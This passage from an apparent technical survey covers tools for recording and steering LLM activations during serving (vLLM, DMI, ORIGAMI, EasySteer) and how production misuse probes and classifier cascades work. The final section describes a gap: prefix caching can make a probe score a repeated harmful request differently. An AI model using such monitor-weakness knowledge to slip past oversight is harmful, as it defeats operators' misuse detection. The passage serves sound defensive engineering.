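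vLLM's feature for saving hidden states reuses its support for speculative decoding, where a small draft model proposes tokens and the large model checks them. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM loads a dummy draft model that receives these states and only saves them. Because the states are stored in the same kind of memory as the attention keys and values, the feature also works with prefix caching. The feature can't change activations, and it saves them only for prompt tokens.

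Another system, DMI, records more than vLLM's feature. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* compares them on Qwen3-4B, where vLLM saves 37 hidden-state arrays per request and DMI makes about 438 recordings per forward pass, which amounts to 13 times as much data per token. DMI covers both prefill and decode, but it can't save attention weights with fused kernels either. The DMI paper, *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026), proposes explicit policies that adjust how much DMI records to the available memory, storage and connection speed.

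Researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for need such recordings. Running a finished probe inside the server uses far fewer resources, because the probe returns a score of only a few bytes.

### Restricted languages and general code

ORIGAMI requires each app to declare its sites before the model runs, so its compiler can prepare memory, fix the order of apps and reject impossible conditions. This requirement limits what an intervention can express, but it makes the speed and the checks possible. No compiler can do the same for every NNsight trace, because the code can select its sites while it runs.

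EasySteer's three modes show the same trade-off within one library. Adding one fixed vector is simple enough to record in the graph, while more complex steering needs Python and runs more slowly. ORIGAMI also evaluates conditions on the GPU, so its conditional steering stays fast.

Many research experiments can't be written in ORIGAMI's language. It can't express activation patching between two requests, because the server may process them at different times, or attribution patching, because that needs gradients. Custom kernels allow a wider range of calculations, but they are the part that ORIGAMI doesn't verify. Compiling effect handlers away, as effecax does in JAX, allows more general programs, but nobody appears to have tried it in a serving system.

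### Monitors in commercial products

Companies already run probes on their users' requests, and these monitors need only a few of the features that research tools offer. Blum and colleagues cite two 2026 papers by model developers. In one, about Gemini's misuse probes, Kramár and colleagues at Google found that a monitor needs different probes to stay effective when the kind of input changes. An operator must therefore be able to replace a probe without stopping the service.

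Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic evaluated a cascade of classifiers on real traffic. More sophisticated probes run only on requests that look suspicious, so ordinary requests need little extra computation. This requires an interface in which the result of one read can trigger another. ORIGAMI supports conditional writes but doesn't list conditional reads. Once the first probe's score reaches the CPU, the server could switch on the second probe for the next token. However, Blum and colleagues don't describe changing a request's selection of probes while it runs.

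Goodfire built a detector of personal information for the Japanese company Rakuten without changing the main model's server. The detector's probes read a separate "sidecar" model, so a second model has to process the text.

A monitor also has to work with prefix caching. If a probe averages its scores over the whole prompt and the server reuses most of that prompt from the cache, the probe receives only the last few tokens. A harmful request could then get a different score the second time someone sends it. To prevent this, the server has to store the probe's scores, or the activations they come from, with the cached blocks.
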